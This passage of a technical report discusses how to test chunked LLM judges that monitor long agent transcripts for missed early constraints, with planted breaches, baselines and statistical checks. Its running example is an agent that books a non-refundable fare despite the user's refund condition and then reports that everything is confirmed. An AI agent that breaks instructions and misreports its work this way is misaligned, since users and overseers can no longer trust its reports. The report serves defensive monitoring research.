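Xu and colleagues also prove that splitting must eventually outperform a single reading if the loss from a single reading grows faster than in proportion to length while the loss per chunk stays below a fixed limit. The proof doesn't establish the length at which this happens, and its first assumption may not hold for a strong model at practical lengths. Even GPT-4o looked up every value correctly at 128,000 tokens. All the models in their experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the length at which splitting starts to help is probably greater for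 current models.

Three smaller experiments in the same study also bear on the design of a judge:

- Adding an overlap of 1,000 tokens did not reliably help Llama. With 16,000-token chunks, its score for open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 and its score for summaries rose from 0.24 to 0.25. The hidden-speaker score didn't change.
- Searching for relevant passages raised Llama's score for looking up values from 0.15 to about 0.8. It lowered the score for open questions from 0.56 to 0.38 with one search method and 0.14 with another. A search may therefore find a booking number but miss evidence that doesn't resemble the question.
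- Testing each chunk size on only five documents was enough to find the best size, or one almost as good, for open questions and summaries. A developer can choose a chunk size with a similar pilot, but five runs would be too few if the failures of interest are rare.

### Details a summary can omit

A summary can leave out most of a text and still be good. BooookScore counts the inclusion of a detail that doesn't matter to the plot as an error, and in a summary of the trip, "created, unpaid" could easily look like such a detail. The sentence "The agent booked a hotel, changed the travel plans and confirmed everything" is coherent and outlines the run, but a judge that received only this sentence would pass the run. High scores for a summarization method therefore don't show that it keeps what a judge needs.

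Books also have no tool state. Facts in a novel can change, such as where a character lives, but the author usually reminds the reader of the important ones, while an agent's transcript may mention an unpaid booking only once. Book summaries also rarely depend on events that didn't happen, whereas the verdict on the hotel does. VitaBench's comparison of windows with full transcripts is small, but it is closer to this problem than any of the book studies.

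Claim checking carries over better. The message at turn 59 contains three claims about earlier turns, just as a summary contains claims about its source, and a metric such as SCALE could check them with little change. But the agent claimed nothing about the purchase at turn 47 when it made it, so a checker that only looks for unsupported claims would skip that turn. The developer has to supply the claim, for example by turning the user's request into the statement "every booking the agent made is refundable".

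## How to test whether a chunked judge still sees early facts

To find out which facts a chunked judge loses, a developer can plant a constraint or a tool result at one turn of a transcript and a breach at a later turn, then check whether the judge reports the breach. The developer runs the same transcripts through six designs: a full reading, independent chunks, overlapping windows, chunks with a pinned header, chunks with running notes, and chunks with checklist state. No published study appears to compare all six on the same transcripts.

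### Planting the facts

The starting transcripts should be ones in which people found no faults, because an existing fault would make a correct flag look like a false alarm. The developer then makes four versions of each. For the refund condition in the trip, they would be:

| | Non-refundable fare at turn 47 | Refundable fare at turn 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund condition at turn 2 | Breach | No breach |
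| No refund condition | No breach | No breach |

A judge that flags every non-refundable fare would flag both versions in the first column. It would find all the breaches, but its false alarms would show that it wasn't using the condition.

Other turns can let the judge answer correctly without seeing turn 2. The closing message at turn 59 contradicts the purchase, so for this part of the test the developer should shorten it to something like "Your trip is arranged". If the agent repeats the condition midway through the run, the developer should measure the distance from the last repetition.

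To vary the distance, the developer can keep the breach at turn 47 and put the condition at turn 2, 12, 22, 32 or 42. This gives distances of 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5 turns without changing the transcript's length. A header that copies only the opening messages would miss the later conditions, so it needs a first pass that finds them. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, tested agents' memory by keeping the relevant sessions fixed and adding irrelevant ones. That method leaves the condition at the start but makes the transcript longer. Using both methods helps separate the effects of distance and length.

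The planted facts should include prohibitions, because Salle and colleagues found that summaries are especially likely to drop them. A test without prohibitions would make running notes look much safer than they are.

The test should also include breaches that build up over several actions, such as three bookings that together exceed a spending limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor for agents' actions that caught 38 of 40 local breaches and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. The gap could be chance at these sample sizes, but a chunked judge seems most likely to miss cumulative breaches.

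### Positions a judge could guess

If every breach is at turn 47, a judge that always names turn 47 gets a perfect score without reading anything. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found a similar problem in existing data. They tested a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one, using runs in which customer-service agents failed without raising an error. The rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs, and it beat a GPT-4o judge on all three.

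The way the failures were labeled explains this result. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to find the earliest action that put the goal out of reach, and found such an action in only 66 of them. In the rest, the goal was still reachable when the agent gave up, so by convention the label went to that point, usually near the end. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

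A developer who plants a breach knows exactly where it is, but can still create a pattern by accident. Breaches should be spread evenly across the transcript and across positions within a chunk. The correction that Naagarajan and Streif propose also works for a judge that names the turn of a planted breach:

1. Score three rules that always name the first, middle or last turn, and a rule that picks a turn at random.
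2. Choose the best of the three fixed rules on a random half of the transcripts and score it on the other half. Repeat with many random halves and average the scores.
3. Subtract this average from the judge's accuracy, and calculate the uncertainty of the difference.
4. When testing several designs, correct for the number of comparisons.

For planted breaches, it makes sense to add a baseline that always picks the turn where breaches are most often planted. If the best baseline finds the right turn 25% of the time and the judge finds it 40% of the time, the judge's gain over that baseline is 15 percentage points.

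A judge can also guess the answer from the transcript's length. In the same study, the number of steps alone separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.716. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The developer should therefore replace turns instead of inserting them, so that all four versions are equally long.

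The style of the planted text also matters. One detector compared the wording of each run with that of successful runs, and its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model wrote the simulated user's messages. The same writer or model should therefore produce the replaced turns in all four versions.

### Changing one thing at a time

The judge model, the question, the chunk size and the rule for combining verdicts should stay the same throughout the test. Independent chunks are the natural baseline, because each of the other chunked designs adds shared turns, a header, notes or a checklist.

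The wording of the question can spoil the comparison. "Did the agent break the refund condition?" repeats the constraint in every chunk, which has the same effect as adding a pinned header to the independent chunks. "Did the agent break any instruction or make a false statement?" avoids this. A checklist's criteria repeat the constraint too, so the test also needs a version of the checklist that keeps the criteria but doesn't carry their values from one chunk to the next. VitaBench's experiment did not include this comparison.

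*StepShield* (2026), which tests how early monitors detect rogue agents, changed only the number of earlier steps that its judge received.

| Earlier steps given to the judge | Violations found | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 510 ms |
| 3 | 60% | 620 ms |
| 5 | 62% | 710 ms |
| All | 60% | 850 ms |

More context made the judge slower and barely more accurate. But the runs had at most 20 steps, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge handles a constraint stated 45 turns earlier.

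A similar experiment in *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of predicting agents' safety violations, also measured false alarms. Giving the judge three steps of context raised detection from 52.6% to 57.9% and false alarms from 38.2% to 47.1%. A test without safe runs would have missed the increase in false alarms. The percentages are consistent with two more detections among 38 violating runs and three more false alarms among 34 safe ones, so both changes could be due to chance.

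The developer tests every design on the same transcripts, so the results can be compared pair by pair. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often persistent agents break workplace rules, uses McNemar's exact test for this comparison, counting only the pairs on which two conditions give different results. Suppose a judge with a header finds 12 breaches that a judge with independent chunks misses, and misses three that the other finds. If the two designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

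McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so each original transcript should contribute only one pair. To include all the versions, the developer can use a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples. Each resample should draw whole transcripts with all their versions, much as *Unfinished-Bench* resamples its 97 scenarios.

### Detection, false alarms and shifted cuts

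The main measure is the share of planted breaches that the judge finds at each distance. A flag should count only if it identifies the right turn and instruction, since a judge may flag the transcript for an unrelated reason. Answers of "unknown" need a separate count because a person can still review those cases. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* missed seven of 120 violations and returned "unknown" for six more.

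Shao and colleagues also report the point at which reliability first falls below 70%. A developer can find the same point for distance, but should also look at the whole curve. In their study, the model Qwen3-8B with one memory system scored 53.5% with no irrelevant sessions and 52.2% with the largest number tested. Extra sessions hardly affected it, but it was already too unreliable without them.

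The false-alarm rate is the share of versions without a breach that the judge flags. It matters more in use than in a test, because real breaches are usually rarer than planted ones. Naagarajan and Streif calculated precision, the share of flagged runs that failed, for a detector that flags 10% of successful runs. Precision was 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures, so its precision would be about 86% in a test with equal numbers of failed and successful runs. Developers should therefore calculate precision from the failure rate they expect in use.

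Cut-shift consistency measures how much the verdict depends on where the chunks begin. The developer moves all the cut points by the same number of turns, judges the transcripts again and records how often the verdict stays the same. For example, if a user complains about an error three turns after it occurs, both turns would fall in the same 10-turn chunk at seven of the ten possible shifts. A judge that needs both turns would therefore give different verdicts at different shifts.

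High consistency doesn't make a judge accurate. The request at turn 2 and the purchase at turn 47 never share a 10-turn chunk, so a judge of independent chunks could miss the breach at all ten shifts and be perfectly consistent. Some changes are also random, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To allow for this, the developer should judge each transcript several times with the same cuts and calculate

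effect of the cuts = disagreement between shifts − disagreement between repeats

where disagreement is the share of pairs of verdicts that differ.

### What the notes keep and cost

When a judge with running notes misses a breach, either the notes lost the constraint or the judge failed to use it. Final verdicts can't separate these causes. *StreamMemBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates them for personal assistants that learn about a user from recordings of daily life, delivered in five-minute segments. After each segment, the software runs a fidelity check: it collects what the memory system has just written, and a model checks whether this contains a particular fact from the segment. A paraphrase passes only if it has the right person, time and factual status. A separate test gives the assistant a task that depends on the fact.

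The table shows four of the eight systems, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Memory system | Fact kept | Fact used in the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Original text with search | 100% | 28.0% |
| Extracted facts with search | 71.5% | 30.9% |
| Mem0 | 60.7% | 35.0% |
| MemOS | 68.0% | 2.9% |

When Liu and colleagues inspected some of MemOS's failures, they found that the needed fact was often in memory but the search had not retrieved it. Running notes avoid that problem because their whole text goes into the prompt, although the judge can still overlook a line. Human annotators agreed with 96.1% of the fidelity verdicts, with a kappa of 0.70.

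Liu and colleagues check each fact once, just after its segment. Judges rewrite running notes after every chunk, so the developer should repeat the check each time:

share kept after chunk k = planted facts still in the notes after chunk k / facts planted by then

For a constraint, the check should also require the same force, so "Prefers refundable bookings" should fail if the user required them. For tool state, the check should require the current status.

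The result also depends on the model doing the checking. When Salle and colleagues examined summaries of real coding sessions, one model found that the summaries had dropped 19% of the users' constraints, and another found 24.5%. People should therefore check a sample by hand.

The developer can then compare the notes that the judge received with its verdict:

| Notes given to the judge | Breach found | Breach missed |
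|---|---|---|
| Contain the constraint | The design worked | The judge didn't use the notes |
| Lack the constraint | The judge guessed or had another clue | The notes lost the constraint |

The resources a design uses include calls, tokens and waiting time, and the calls that write notes count too. Shorter notes can take more tokens to produce. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Mem0 stored 569 bytes per segment and used about 15,000 tokens, while the system that extracted facts stored 1,789 bytes and used about 5,300.

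### Checking against human labels

Planted breaches are probably easier to recognise than real ones, so the developer should also test the best design on real transcripts that people have labelled. Inspect Scout accepts a validation set, which lists transcripts and the expected answer for each. According to Meridian Labs' *Validation*, Scout reports the percentage of answers that match. When breaches are rare, a judge that never reports one can still get a high percentage, so the developer should calculate the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

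Another Scout rule could mislead the developer of a chunked judge. When a scanner returns several results under one label, validation passes if at least one matches the expected value. Suppose the developer splits a clean transcript into six chunks and keeps a result for each, and five are correct but one is a false alarm. Read literally, the rule would pass that transcript despite the false alarm. The developer can avoid this by validating the combined verdict.

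Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend drawing the validation set from every category of answer and including transcripts the scanner did not flag, since these contain the cases it missed. The human raters should not see the scanner's answers. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* adds that one annotator can be enough for an objective question, while a subjective one may need several. For example, one annotator could check whether a fare is refundable, but judging whether the agent handled the trip carefully may take several.

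Dubois and colleagues built a scanner that detects agents refusing a task. It achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 runs, although they name GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and attribute the score to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. A chunked judge is unlikely to do as well at detecting breaches of an early constraint. Refusals are probably easier to recognise, and this scanner read whole transcripts because an agent that refuses at first may comply later.

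After reviewing the errors, Dubois and colleagues refined the definition of one category and checked the scanner against the same runs again. A developer who does this should keep a second labelled set for the final measurement. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length and the right size for a validation set as open questions, so a developer should at least include long transcripts and report the results for those transcripts separately.

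### The six designs on the trip

The table below applies the six designs to the original trip transcript. Its results are inferred from what each judge receives, not measured. Each overlapping window has 10 turns and shares two with the next. The other chunked designs use safe cuts after turns 10, 21, 31, 41 and 51.

| Design | Refund condition broken at turn 47 | Train seat cancelled at turn 44 | Hotel still unpaid at turn 59 |
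|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Yes, if the judge connects turns 2 and 47 | Yes, if it connects turns 33 and 44 | Yes, if it recalls turn 21 and notices that no payment followed |
| Independent chunks | No | Partly: the judge sees the cancellation but not the reservation | No |
| Overlapping windows | No, unless they share at least 45 turns | Partly, unless they share at least 11 turns | No, unless they share at least 38 turns |
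| Pinned header | Yes, if the header includes the request at turn 2 | Partly, as with independent chunks | No, because the header contains no tool state |
| Running notes | Yes, if the request survives four writes | Yes, if the notes record the reservation | Yes, if "unpaid" survives four writes |
| Checklist state | Yes, if the condition is a criterion | Yes, if the seat is a criterion and its value can change back to false | Yes, if payment is a criterion and its value starts as false |

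These entries are predictions that the planted test can check, and the row for independent chunks also checks the test itself. The judge of turns 42 to 51 receives the same text whether or not the user set a refund condition at turn 2, so it should flag the non-refundable fare equally often in both versions, apart from random variation. If it flags the fare more often when the condition is present, the condition has probably leaked into the chunk or the prompt.
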